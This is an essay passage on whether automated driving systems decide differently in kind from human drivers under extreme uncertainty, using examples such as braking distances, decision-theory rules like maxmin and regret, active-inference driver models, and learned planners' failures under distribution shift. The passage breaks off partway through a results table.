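# Whether machine decisions under extreme uncertainty differ in kind from human judgement in high-stakes driving

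## The claim, and how people and machines decide on the road

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human controlling it. Waymo, a US company, uses such a system to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The system makes decisions that a driver used to make, such as how fast to pass a school or how much room to leave a cyclist. Most of these decisions are routine, but occasionally a car meets a situation of extreme uncertainty, in which the stakes are high, there is little time, and the driver or driving system either cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes or has not identified all of them.

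Some philosophers and engineers hold that people and machines decide in fundamentally different ways in an emergency. They argue that a human driver is alive, has a body, can die and cares what happens, and that none of this is true of a driving system. Many readers conclude that machines are therefore less fit to control a car, but this may be false even if the difference is as deep as its defenders think. What happens in the second or two before a collision helps explain why.

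### One emergency, driven twice

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street with vehicles parked on one side. Some way ahead, a child walks out from behind a van into the car's path.

In a modular driving system, engineers split the work into four stages. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. At first the child is only a small shape at the edge of the van, and the software may need several readings to label it confidently. Prediction software then assigns probabilities to the child walking on, stopping or turning back. The planner generates a set of paths for the car, scores each for collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and comfort, and selects the best. Control software converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle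 repeats many times a second, so the system can quickly correct a wrong first guess about the child.

In the end-to-end design, a single network trained on a large amount of driving maps sensor readings to a path for the car or directly to steering and braking. The network has to do something that amounts to perceiving and predicting, but its engineers do not specify how. They write no rule about children, and nothing inside the network has to correspond to the label "child". Its response when the child appears depends heavily on its training examples.

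Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured that dependence in simulation. They started with a learned planner that worked from a list of visible objects, and so covers only part of an end-to-end design. They trained one version further on ordinary recorded driving alone, and another on an equal mix of ordinary driving and demonstrations of safe escapes from road users who had been out of sight. In 484 new encounters where escape was possible, the version trained without demonstrations hit the other road user 78.4% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the version trained with them. Some of this gain came with slower driving in general, since the version trained with demonstrations also covered less ground when the road was clear. But its collision rate was still about 35 percentage points lower in the cases where it drove at least as far as the other version.

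What does it mean to say that such a system "decides"? Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, offers the clearest mathematical picture. She expected driving systems to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step in a world that the sensors reveal only in part. The system holds a belief *b*, which is a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, and revises it with each observation. A policy maps beliefs to actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward over time:

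V(b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. Engineers choose the rewards, for instance a huge penalty for a collision and a small one for delay. Roff was criticising the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should kill. The puzzle involves one choice with known results, whereas a driving system makes a long series of choices and is sure of very little. Her formula does not fit every design (a network that merely imitates human drivers computes no such sum on the road), but it bears on the whole dispute because it shows how a system can be cautious without fear. Before the child is visible, the system's belief can already include a small probability *p* that somebody is standing behind the van. If a collision carries a penalty *C*, slowing down carries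 a penalty *c*, and slowing would prevent the collision, then slowing is the better choice whenever *pC* is greater than *c*. The system needs a value for *p* to make this comparison.

A human driver must first notice the child, and in real traffic there is often no clear moment at which the stimulus begins. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) therefore treats a driver's response as a revision of belief. The driver expects the road to stay clear, and surprising evidence accumulates until there is enough to set off a response. This is fairly close to Roff's picture of the machine. The startle that tightens the driver's hands on the wheel is an unlearned reflex, while moving the foot from accelerator to brake is a habit that years of practice have made so quick that it needs no thought. Drivers deliberate, in the sense of weighing one course against another, only occasionally. They may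 do so on seeing the school sign, and again that evening when wondering whether they should have swerved, but they have hardly any time for it between the child's first step and the foot reaching the brake.

### The time budget

Rough arithmetic shows how little room there is. These illustrative figures assume a dry road, steady braking at 7 m/s², and a response time of 1.5 seconds for the driver and 0.5 seconds for the driving system. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second.

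| | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m |
| Driving system at 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m |
| Driver at 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 17.5 m |

At equal speeds, the driving system stops the car at about the place where a human driver begins to brake. If the child is 20 metres away, the human driver's car is still travelling at 50 km/h when it reaches the child.

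Neither response time is fixed. A traditional rule of thumb puts a driver's response time at 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion and about half that for an expected one, but the real value depends on the situation. For the machine, *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a simulated expert driver for this same emergency, with a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds. Computing can be much faster. The research system in *REACT* (2025) had an average response latency of 35 to 50 milliseconds. But the sensors must also detect enough of the child for the system to respond, and the brakes must build up pressure, so half a second is a reasonable figure for an example, though it is not a measurement.

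The last row of the table matters more than the comparison above it. A driver who has slowed to 30 km/h before reaching the van stops in a shorter distance than the driving system does from 50 km/h, even though the driver takes a full second longer to respond. Most of the judgement in handling this emergency well comes in the seconds before it, in choosing a speed and a position on the road. Once the child is visible, both the driver and the driving system carry out a response that practice or programming settled long before.

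Ma and colleagues' simulations support this and show how much each part contributes. The researchers separated encounters that a car could still escape after the hidden road user came into view from those it could escape only by seeing the danger earlier. Response time mattered less than one might expect in the first kind, since 378 of the 484 encounters still left a safe manoeuvre open when the response came half a second late. In the second kind, a simple planner that responded only to visible traffic hit the pedestrian in all 61 encounters that involved one. A variant that drove more slowly hit the pedestrian in 11.6% of them, but covered only 23.9 metres in four seconds of clear road, against 40.9 for the simple planner. A third variant, which allowed for possible hidden hazards, did worse than the slower one on both measures, hitting the pedestrian in 23.7% and covering 17.1 metres.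 The recorded background traffic in these simulations could not react, and "no escape" means only that none of the 1,316 manoeuvres the researchers tried was safe. Still, the results strongly suggest that driving more slowly reduces collisions with hidden pedestrians, and that a planner can apply this precaution without having a life to lose.

One can fairly reply that a person set the planner to drive slowly, which fits Roff's own conclusion that the moral questions belong to the engineers who choose a system's objectives. But the engineers make that judgement before any emergency, when they are in no danger and have plenty of time.

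The distinction between reacting and anticipating also matters in the argument over a real crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a vehicle in a queue and was crossing fast between it and a large SUV. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have struck her at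 about 14 mph.

Those numbers come from the company and concern only reaction. For some years Waymo has compared its system with a model driver called NIEON, which *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes as always attentive and never tired. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for some thirty years, thinks this type of comparison leaves out the important part, which is what a driver does before an emergency. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he writes that a careful driver would have adjusted to the double-parked cars and the children before any one child ran out. He considers a child appearing in such a place an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that old drivers have much better safety records than young drivers, despite their slower reflexes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration,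 the federal road-safety regulator, made the same issue central to its inquiry. According to the opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the inquiry aims to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

Koopman admits that he was working from the companies' public statements. His picture of a robot that drives at the limit until something jumps out does not fit well with the 17 mph in the NTSB's later account. That speed may or may not have been slow enough, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published. Nobody in this dispute proposes that the car should have deliberated harder once the girl was visible.

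### The argument in premises

*Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy, 2019) gives the best statement of the claim as it applies to driving. It calls the decisions of AI "inherently different" from human ones because AI lacks moral understanding. The paper points out that the roads are full of situations that involve human values, and that a driving system's choices will affect people's welfare even if it sorts the things around it only by size and shape. Without moral intelligence, the system treats a moral situation as a matter of mass and speed. On this view, it may brake perfectly well for a child without understanding what makes a child different from a rolling dustbin, beyond the categories and penalties that its engineers have supplied.

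Cunneen and colleagues also find the usual case for the machines' safety unconvincing. They object that the figure advocates often cite, that human error contributes to 94% of crashes, covers only bad decisions and leaves out the enormous number of good ones. A driving system has to match those good decisions before the removal of drunk and tired drivers counts as a gain, and it will also introduce errors of its own, from faulty sensors to misclassified objects. They quote an old estimate that somebody who drives 13,000 km a year for fifty years has a better than 99% chance of surviving it, which is a high standard for a new technology to meet. They still accept that automated vehicles will probably be safer than human drivers in the long term.

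Their case does not rely on death or the body, but other work does. For example, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) ties both robustness and care to being vulnerable and mortal. The idea that good judgement depends on caring how things turn out owes much to the philosopher John Haugeland. The full argument therefore combines ideas from several people, not all of whom would accept all of it. Judgement here means deciding what to do when no rule or calculation available to the decider settles the question.

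1. Under extreme uncertainty no calculation settles the choice, so the decider needs judgement.
2. Learned systems extend the patterns in their training, and so they fail under extreme uncertainty.
3. Danger to the driver's own life guides human judgement.
4. The skill of a living body guides it too.
5. So does care, that is, concern for how things turn out, for oneself or for others.
6. Machines have none of these guides, nor any equivalent that does the same work.

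*Conclusion A.* Human and machine decisions under extreme uncertainty differ in kind.

*Conclusion B.* Machines are therefore less fit for safety-critical control.

The argument contains two independent lines of reasoning, and it is possible to accept either one and reject the other. Premises 3 to 6 are about what human beings have and machines lack, and they support A. Premise 2 is about failure, and it supports B whether or not bodies and mortality are relevant, because a system that fails in unfamiliar situations is less fit for them even if people and machines decide in the same way.

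The popular example of the child and the van also fits the premises rather badly. It fits premise 3 badly because a driver behind a windscreen is in almost no danger from a child on foot. The driver's own life is at risk only if avoiding the child means swerving, say into the path of a lorry. If something human guides the driver here, it is more likely to be care for the child, which is premise 5. The example fits premise 1 badly too, because it is common knowledge that children run out from behind parked vehicles. A driver passing the van has therefore conceived of the outcome and lacks at most a good estimate of its probability. This is ambiguity at worst, and far from the case in which something happens that nobody had thought of.

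The short time drivers have to react is also a problem for the argument, though a smaller one than it might seem. If drivers hardly deliberate in an emergency, deliberation cannot be what sets them apart from machines. A defender of the argument can reply that fear, bodily skill and care affect driving without deliberation, because they shape the habits that take over when there is no time to think and make a driver slow down near a school without quite knowing why. This reply is sensible, but it turns the argument into a claim about how people acquire good driving habits, and it leaves open whether a machine could acquire equally good ones in some other way.

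### Three senses of "different"

The claim that machine decisions under extreme uncertainty differ in kind from human judgement is vague until someone specifies the difference. A difference in kind is presumably one that no mere improvement, such as a faster sensor or a larger training set, would remove. People and driving systems can differ in at least three respects. They differ in conduct if they would do different things in the same situation. They differ in mechanism if they reach their actions by different processes, whether or not the actions differ. They differ in stake if the outcome matters to the human who decides but not to the machine.

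A human driver and a driving system can differ in mechanism, conduct or stake alone. Suppose each faces the child and the van in a separate simulator. There is no real child, so nothing important depends on the result for either of them, and they don't differ in stake. If both brake at the same instant, the driver out of habit and the system by scoring possible paths, they differ only in mechanism. If the system instead uses the driver's own rule, perhaps to brake once the child's image grows faster than a certain threshold, but with a slightly lower threshold, it brakes sooner and they differ only in conduct. If the thresholds are equal and both are on a real street, they differ only in stake, because the driver may never get over hitting the child, while the outcome (on the usual view of present machines) doesn't matter to the system at all.

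The driver's rule may well leave out part of the driver's process, since fear also plays a role on a real street. Whether two mechanisms count as the same therefore depends on how finely one describes them. Nerve cells and computer chips always differ at the finest level, and if that were enough, conclusion A would be true but trivial. At a coarse enough level, where both the driver and the driving system revise a belief and then act on it, A looks false. Its defenders need a difference between these levels, in how options come to matter to the one choosing, and they need to show that better engineering could not remove it.

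Even if they succeed, B does not follow. Suppose a child is 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, with the same figures as before. The driver, full of dread and concern, starts to brake with about 4 metres left and hits the child at roughly 42 km/h. The driving system, to which nothing matters, stops with about 4 metres to spare. A can be entirely true of this pair, yet the driving system is the better one to have on that street. A single invented case cannot show that B is false in general, and the result would favour the driver if the driver were travelling at 30 km/h. But it does show that B needs its own support. Anyone arguing from A to B has to establish that the lack of fear, bodily skill or care changes what a driving system does, that the change is for the worse, and that this happens often enough to outweigh the benefits of responding sooner and never getting tired. Cunneen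 and colleagues hold that the decisions are inherently different but still expect the machines to be safer. They evidently see no contradiction in this, and they are right. A driving system can also be less fit to drive than a person without differing in kind, for example when it has mud on its cameras.

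## Deciding when probabilities are unknown or the event was not foreseen

According to Premise 1, no calculation settles a choice under extreme uncertainty, so the decider needs judgement. Whether this is true depends on what the decider doesn't know. A driver may know everything that could happen without knowing how likely each outcome is, and decision theorists have several rules for that case. They have much less to offer a driver who has never thought of what is about to happen.

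Suppose a cardboard box lies in a car's lane and is either empty or has something solid inside. Driving on does no harm if the box is empty and 100 units of harm if it isn't. Braking hard does 5 units of harm either way, because it jolts the passengers and may cause a car behind to hit theirs. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions affect the choice.

| | Box empty | Box solid |
|---|---|---|
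| Drive on | 0 | 100 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 5 |

### When the probability is known

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) gave economists their standard terms for such cases, using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight, writing about business profit, argued that a firm that knows the odds can treat its losses over many ventures as a fixed cost, even though it can't predict how any one venture will turn out. The same applies to boxes. If a taxi fleet meets 1,000 of them and 3% are solid, driving on costs 3,000 in total and braking costs 5,000. The fleet does better to drive on and pay for the damage, provided that the figure of 100 for hitting a solid box covers the harm.

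For a single box, driving on has an expected loss of 100*p*, where *p* is the probability that the box is solid. Braking is better when *p* is above 0.05. This is the same comparison as for the child who might be behind the van, and a machine can make it at least as well as a person.

Engineers can also make a planner more cautious than it would be if it minimised expected cost. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), a review of how brains, vehicles and the people around those vehicles deal with uncertainty, lists several ways of turning a spread of possible costs into one number. One is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, say the worst 10%. If *p* is 0.03, the worst tenth includes all the cases in which the box is solid, so its average cost is 30. A planner that minimises this number brakes, while one that minimises expected cost drives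 on. Both have the same information and calculate correctly, but they act differently because their engineers wanted different degrees of caution.

### When only a range is known

Knight's treatment of risk requires the decision-maker to know all the alternative possibilities and be able to find the probability of each. Knight thought that people mostly have partial knowledge, and that they act on opinions of varying quality. Someone who knows the possibilities but not their probabilities faces ambiguity.

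Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat ambiguity differently from risk. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. When the prize is the same, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first makes sense only if black is less likely than red, but the second makes sense only if black is more likely, because yellow wins under both options there.

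These people are not maximising expected utility for any set of probabilities, which one could take as evidence for premise 1. But Ellsberg called their behaviour deliberate and orderly. He held that a simple decision rule could describe it, and if so, a machine can follow that rule too.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule of this kind, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decider works with a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values each action *a* by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

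V(a) = min E_p[u(a)], taken over all p in C

The decider then picks the action with the highest V. Suppose the probability of a solid box lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.20. Driving on has an expected loss between 1 and 20, and braking has a loss of 5. With losses as negative utilities, V is −20 for driving on and −5 for braking, so a driver who follows the rule brakes.

Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't prevent calculation, but it leaves open which calculation to use. Most sensible rules lead to the same action in this example, but they differ if the range is only 0.01 to 0.06. The worst expected loss from driving on is then 6, so maxmin still favours braking. At the middle of the range, the expected loss from driving on is only 3.5, which is less than for braking. A rule that limits regret also favours driving on, because driving on can turn out at most 1 worse than braking, whereas braking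 can turn out 4 worse than driving on. The facts about the box don't determine which rule is right, so a defender of premise 1 can fairly say that choosing one takes judgement. But drivers hardly make this choice on the road, and for a driving system the engineers make it beforehand.

Maxmin also has a serious drawback, because it makes a decider who knows very little extremely timid. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, a car following the rule brakes hard for every box and, by the same reasoning, for every carrier bag. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a car that plans for the worst case on a highway and keeps so far from other traffic that it misses every exit on the way to the airport.

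A neural network commonly produces a single probability rather than a range, and Cooke and colleagues note that such networks tend to be overconfident. One remedy is an ensemble, in which engineers train several networks and compare their outputs. If five networks put the probability of a solid box at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.20, the spread is a crude version of the range above. The spread comes with no guarantee, because networks trained on similar data can all be wrong together, and learned systems do fail in unfamiliar conditions. Another method, conformal prediction, puts bounds around a forecast that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time on average. According to the review, researchers have so far applied it only to forecasts with a single mode, so it does not yet cover cases such as a pedestrian who may either cross or wait.

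The review describes human estimates in much the same terms. The brain receives noisy signals, some of them up to 100 milliseconds late, gives more weight to the more reliable senses, and forms a belief about the state of the world. The person then acts in light of the possible losses, and people differ in how much they mind variation in the result. On this account, brains and vehicles both infer the state of the world and then make a risk-weighted choice. The two notions of risk differ mainly in that researchers infer a person's attitude to risk from behaviour, whereas engineers choose the vehicle's.

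This is only weak evidence against a difference in kind. Much of the evidence about brains concerns basic perception and the control of movement, and Cooke and colleagues concede that mechanistic models of the brain are far from handling problems as complex as those in robotics. The shared structure is also a coarse description. According to the review, emotion and motivation drive human decisions as well, and fear may be important in how people weigh a risk.

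### When nobody has listed what happens

Suppose the box fell from a lorry that also spilled diesel on the road in front of the box. Neither the driver nor the engineers have thought of this. Hard braking, which looked like the safe choice, now sends the car sliding into the next lane at a cost of, say, 80.

Neither formula covers an unforeseen event. Expected cost is an average over "empty" and "solid", and every distribution in the maxmin set also divides all its probability between those two. Even a decider who prepares for the worst therefore considers only the possibilities already listed.

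Adding an entry called "something else" hardly helps. The decider has to estimate how much harm each action would cause if something else happened, but without knowing what that is, has no reason to give one action a higher figure than the other. If the new entry has a fixed small probability, it adds the same amount to the expected harm of both actions, and their ranking doesn't change. If its probability could be anything up to 1 and its harm is very high, both actions have the same worst case, so comparing worst cases doesn't favour either one. Either way, the calculation provides no reason to brake gently.

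Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, laid down principles for choosing by expected utility when nobody supplies the probabilities. He regarded the theory as valid only in small worlds. As *Making decisions in large worlds* explains, he illustrated this limit with two proverbs: in a small world, you can always look before you leap, but in a large world, there are some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them. A real street is a large world, unlike the box with its two possible states.

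At least the first half of Premise 1 is therefore well supported for cases of unawareness. But some policies help against hazards that nobody has listed, so the decider does not necessarily need judgement at the moment of danger.

The obvious alternative is to slow early. Suppose lifting off the accelerator well before the box carries a loss of 1 and lets the driver see whether the box is solid in time to steer gently round it. Steering round a solid box adds a loss of 2. The expected loss is then 1 + 2*p*, which runs from 1.02 to 1.40 over the original range, far below the 5 for braking hard. Driving straight on has a lower expected loss only if *p* is less than about 0.0102.

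Slowing is thus a good choice even if the list is complete. It also helps with the diesel, although nobody chose it for that reason. The driver no longer has to brake hard, has longer to notice the sheen on the road, and brings less energy into any crash. A car at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. Slowing helps with many different surprises because so many are more dangerous at speed and require room to manoeuvre. Slowing is not always safer, since doing it sharply with a lorry close behind may itself create the danger. But it can work better than trying to work out what might be there, as it did in Ma and colleagues' simulations.

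If people have some further resource, the best candidate is the ability to think of new possibilities on the spot. A driver who has never heard of diesel spills may see a shiny patch, think of ice, and stay off the brake. That response suits diesel too, because both reduce a tyre's grip, though they have little else in common. Knight described something like this. He thought that a finite intelligence copes with the endless variety of things by grouping them differently for different purposes, so that a likeness in some respects is enough to predict a likeness in others.

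Connecting the two looks like real judgement, and a system whose engineers fixed its categories in advance can't do it. A system with broad knowledge of the world might be able to, since it may have learned that shiny patches are often slippery. Knight suspected that liability to error distinguished conscious inference from machinery, because machines, "generally speaking, do not make mistakes", but he immediately doubted whether one could argue from the crude machines that people had built. His doubt was justified, since perception software can mistake a shadow for a box. A driver or driving system must also connect the patch with ice before the tyres reach it, and slowing early gives either one more time to do so.

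### Simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people deal with uncertainty through heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. A fielder running to catch a high ball watches it and adjusts running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder gets to where the ball comes down without calculating its path or estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. Drivers have similar rules, such as staying two seconds behind the car in front.

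Gigerenzer also makes the stronger claim that a simple rule can do better than an elaborate calculation. A calculation requires estimates, and estimates from limited experience are often wrong. Suppose that 10% of boxes are solid and that a driver has met 20 of them. There is a 12% chance that none was solid and a 27% chance that exactly one was. So in 39% of cases the driver's experience suggests a probability of 0.05 or less and gives no reason to brake, although braking is better. A driver who brakes for every box avoids this mistake without needing any experience of boxes. But the same driver does worse on a road where only 1% of boxes are solid, taking a loss of 5 each time to avoid an expected loss of 1. Gigerenzer accepts this, and holds that how well a heuristic works depends on how well it fits its environment.

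The case for heuristics counts against premise 1, which it is meant to defend. A heuristic is a rule, and engineers can program it, usually more easily than a full calculation. If people handle extreme uncertainty by heuristics, then a rule available to them settles the choice and they do not need judgement. A defender of the premise could reply that the skill lies in knowing which heuristic suits the situation. That is a better argument, but it needs evidence that people choose well among their rules in unfamiliar situations, with hardly any time to choose.

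### A model driver that slows down and looks

Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, tried to capture human caution in a single formula. The researchers, from Waymo and two American universities, used active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Their model driver compares plans, each a sequence of actions over the next four seconds, and chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

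G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

In the first term, *o* stands for the driver's future observations, and P gives a high probability to those the driver prefers. −log P(o) measures surprise, which here means how far an observation departs from what the driver wants to observe. The model's preferred speed is 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 1, so driving at 7 m/s adds 4.5 to the surprise at each step, while a conflict with a pedestrian adds far more. In the second term, *s* is the hidden state of the world, Q is the driver's belief about it, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far an observation would shift that belief. Because this term is subtracted, a plan scores better if the driver will learn from it.

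The researchers tested the model on a case much like the child and the van. The model driver approached a parked vehicle at 10 m/s with a 20% belief that a pedestrian was behind it. It slowed down until it could see behind the vehicle, found nobody there, and sped up again. The first term alone produced this behaviour. When the researchers allowed the car to move sideways, it also moved left to get an earlier view, and resolved the uncertainty after about two seconds instead of three. The second term produced that movement because it rewards gaining information, and settling a 20% belief one way or the other provides about 0.72 bits.

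Further simulations gave the model driver an incentive to look away from the road, for instance at a phone. It drove more slowly and drifted more in its lane than when it kept its eyes on the road. In a narrower lane, it looked away more often but for less time. Earlier studies of human drivers had found similar effects.

The match with human driving is only qualitative. The researchers set the parameters by hand and assumed that the pedestrian, if present, would always step out at one particular place. They left out habit and the timing of responses, which matter most once a child is in the road. The simulations therefore show that one formula can produce cautious driving, but not that people use it. They still pose a problem for premise 1, because slowing down when in doubt and moving over for a better look are behaviours one might attribute to human judgement.

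The model does less well when its beliefs are wrong. In one simulation, the driver began with a 0% belief in a pedestrian, although the true chance was supposed to be 20%. It passed the parked vehicle at full speed and, even when free to move sideways, did not try to get a better view. Engström and colleagues compare this to a novice or a drunk driver. This case is also the closest the model comes to unawareness. If the driver gives the pedestrian zero probability, it has no conflict to avoid and nothing to find out, so the formula produces no caution.

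Engström and colleagues write that, in active inference, organisms must seek out the observations they prefer in order to stay in existence, and that this distinguishes such preferences from a reward imposed from outside. But in these simulations the researchers imposed the preferences themselves, and the model driver still slowed down. The calculation therefore works without a need to survive, whatever that need contributes to the preferences of living drivers.

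Data from real traffic give modest support to the idea that drivers look for information before they decide. In *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied 796 merges onto a congested Chinese highway. They argue that drivers act to reduce their uncertainty before they commit, for example by making tentative moves to find out whether the car behind will give way. The researchers trained a network to predict the merging car's path, worked out which features of the traffic mattered most to its predictions, and found that a measure of uncertainty over those features fell during the merge. But the measure comes from the network's predictions, not from the drivers' minds, and uncertainty about a merge would presumably fall as the merge nears completion even if the driver wasn't trying to reduce it.

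### Known outcomes and unsettled values

Much of the philosophical discussion of driving emergencies uses trolley cases, which Roff criticised because their outcomes are known. They are also a poor test of premise 1, because what people or machines do when they know the outcomes is very little evidence of what they would do without that knowledge. In a trolley version of the box example, the driver would know that the box was solid, that hitting it would kill a passenger, and that braking would kill a motorcyclist behind. The driver would have no probabilities to estimate, and the list of possible outcomes would be complete.

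Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that trolley cases stipulate the facts. They also noted that many people share in programming a car for accidents, and that trolley cases set aside questions of moral and legal responsibility.

Schäffner (2020), in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, extended the comparison to ordinary human driving and concluded that such driving, too, is only a limited guide to how engineers should program a car for a crash. Like Roff, she regards the design of crash algorithms as a human decision, not a machine's. If she is right, the contrast in conclusion A is partly between two human decisions, one made in a hurry and the other in advance. Her analysis assumes that engineers write explicit ethical rules into the software, so it applies less well to networks that learn from recorded driving.

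Schäffner also quotes the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. The commission held in 2017 that real dilemmas depend on the specific situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, and that nobody can program a response that is ethically beyond question. This is close to premise 1. But a driver's split-second reaction is not beyond question either, so the commission's point is not a reason to prefer a human driver.

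Someone who knew all the facts could still be unsure what they ought to do. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty. Her article is mainly about judges, but she introduces the idea with a self-driving car. Even if the car could determine almost exactly what damage each course would cause, and to whom, the person deciding what it should do might be unsure whether it ought to turn.

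In the box example, this uncertainty is about the size of the losses. Suppose the box may contain a live animal, with a known probability of 0.1, and the engineers are undecided between two moral views. The first assigns a loss of 200 to running over the animal, and the second assigns a loss of 2. Driving on has an expected loss of 20 on the first view and 0.2 on the second, compared with 5 for braking. If the engineers think the second view is 70% likely to be right and adopt it, the car drives on. If they weigh both views, driving on has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 6.14, and the car brakes.

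Cox argues that engineers usually have to hardwire a machine's objectives, and that this can rule out any rational response to normative uncertainty. She rejects simply picking an objective, partly because doing so ignores the stakes. For example, engineers who adopt the second view disregard how bad driving on would be if the first were right. They could program the weighted sum instead, but they would then need a single scale for how bad outcomes are under each view, and philosophers disagree about whether such a scale makes sense.

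Normative uncertainty supports premise 1 better than the trolley cases do, because even complete information about the road would not settle how much the animal matters. But it does little to distinguish drivers from machines in an emergency, when a driver has no time to weigh two moral views.

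## What learned driving systems do in situations unlike their training

According to premise 2, learned systems extend the patterns in their training, and so they fail under extreme uncertainty. The first half is close to a definition of machine learning, but the second is an empirical claim. Researchers have tested it in simulators and on recordings of real traffic, and some well-documented failures on public roads also help to assess it.

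The underlying problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in a system's training and those it meets. Suppose a network has learned to drive in Phoenix and then meets snow. Its training rewarded it for matching what drivers did in Phoenix, so it could rely on any regularity that helped it do this. Some of these regularities, such as keeping a distance from the car in front, also hold in snow, but others don't. If the network located the edge of its lane by a white line, it may steer along the edge of a snowdrift. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) warn in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* that end-to-end networks easily pick up such features, which accompany the right action in training but aren't the reason for it.

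### Noise and lack of data

A system that detected unfamiliar situations could at least slow down in them, but you can't tell from a network's ordinary output which situations are unfamiliar. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.5 that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. It may have trained on 10,000 similar pedestrians, half of whom stepped out. The uncertainty then comes from noise in the world, and another 10,000 recordings would not change the figure. Or the pedestrian may be a man on stilts, unlike anything in the training data. In that case 0.5 is little more than a guess, and a few hundred recordings of men on stilts could move it to 0.05 or 0.95. Researchers call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of data epistemic.

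An ensemble can help to separate them. Suppose engineers train four networks from different random starting values, each on a slightly different sample of the recordings. For the ordinary pedestrian, all four give 0.5. For the man on stilts they give 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, because nothing in their training forced them to agree. The average is 0.5 in both cases. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability 0.5 is 0.25, and this is the sum of two terms. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the networks estimates noise, and the variance of *p* between the networks estimates lack of data:

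Ordinary pedestrian: 0.25 = 0.25 + 0

Man on stilts: 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16

This works only if the networks disagree. If every tall, thin shape at the kerb in the recordings was a lamp post, all four networks may give the man on stilts a probability of 0.01. The disagreement term is then zero and the noise term is about 0.01, the same as for a real lamp post. A fifth network would probably not help, since the recordings contain no men on stilts for it to learn from.

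### Planning for the worst model

Filos and colleagues used an ensemble to choose a car's path. Each network estimates how likely an expert driver would be to take a given path. The planner scores every path by the lowest of these estimates and picks the path with the best score:

y* = arg max over y of [min over k of log q_k(y|x)]

Here *y* is a path, *x* is the sensor data, and q_k is network *k*'s estimate. This is the maxmin rule with networks in place of probability distributions. The invented figures below are for a car at its first roundabout. They are logarithms of likelihoods, so a figure closer to zero means the path looks more like expert driving.

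| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
| Round the curve | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −6 |

Two of the three networks score the island higher than the curve, perhaps because most roads in their training went straight on. The island also has the higher average score, so a planner that ranks paths by their average chooses it, while one that ranks them by their lowest score chooses the curve. The island's scores have a variance of 12.7, compared with 0.7 for the curve, and engineers can set an alarm to go off when the variance passes a threshold. But if network 3 had given the island −1.5, both planners would have chosen the island, and the variance would have been below 0.2, so no alarm would have gone off.

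The researchers tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in a driving simulator. The networks learned from an autopilot's driving in a single simulated town. The tasks included hills, roundabouts and turns at odd angles, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives the share of trials in which the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
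|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
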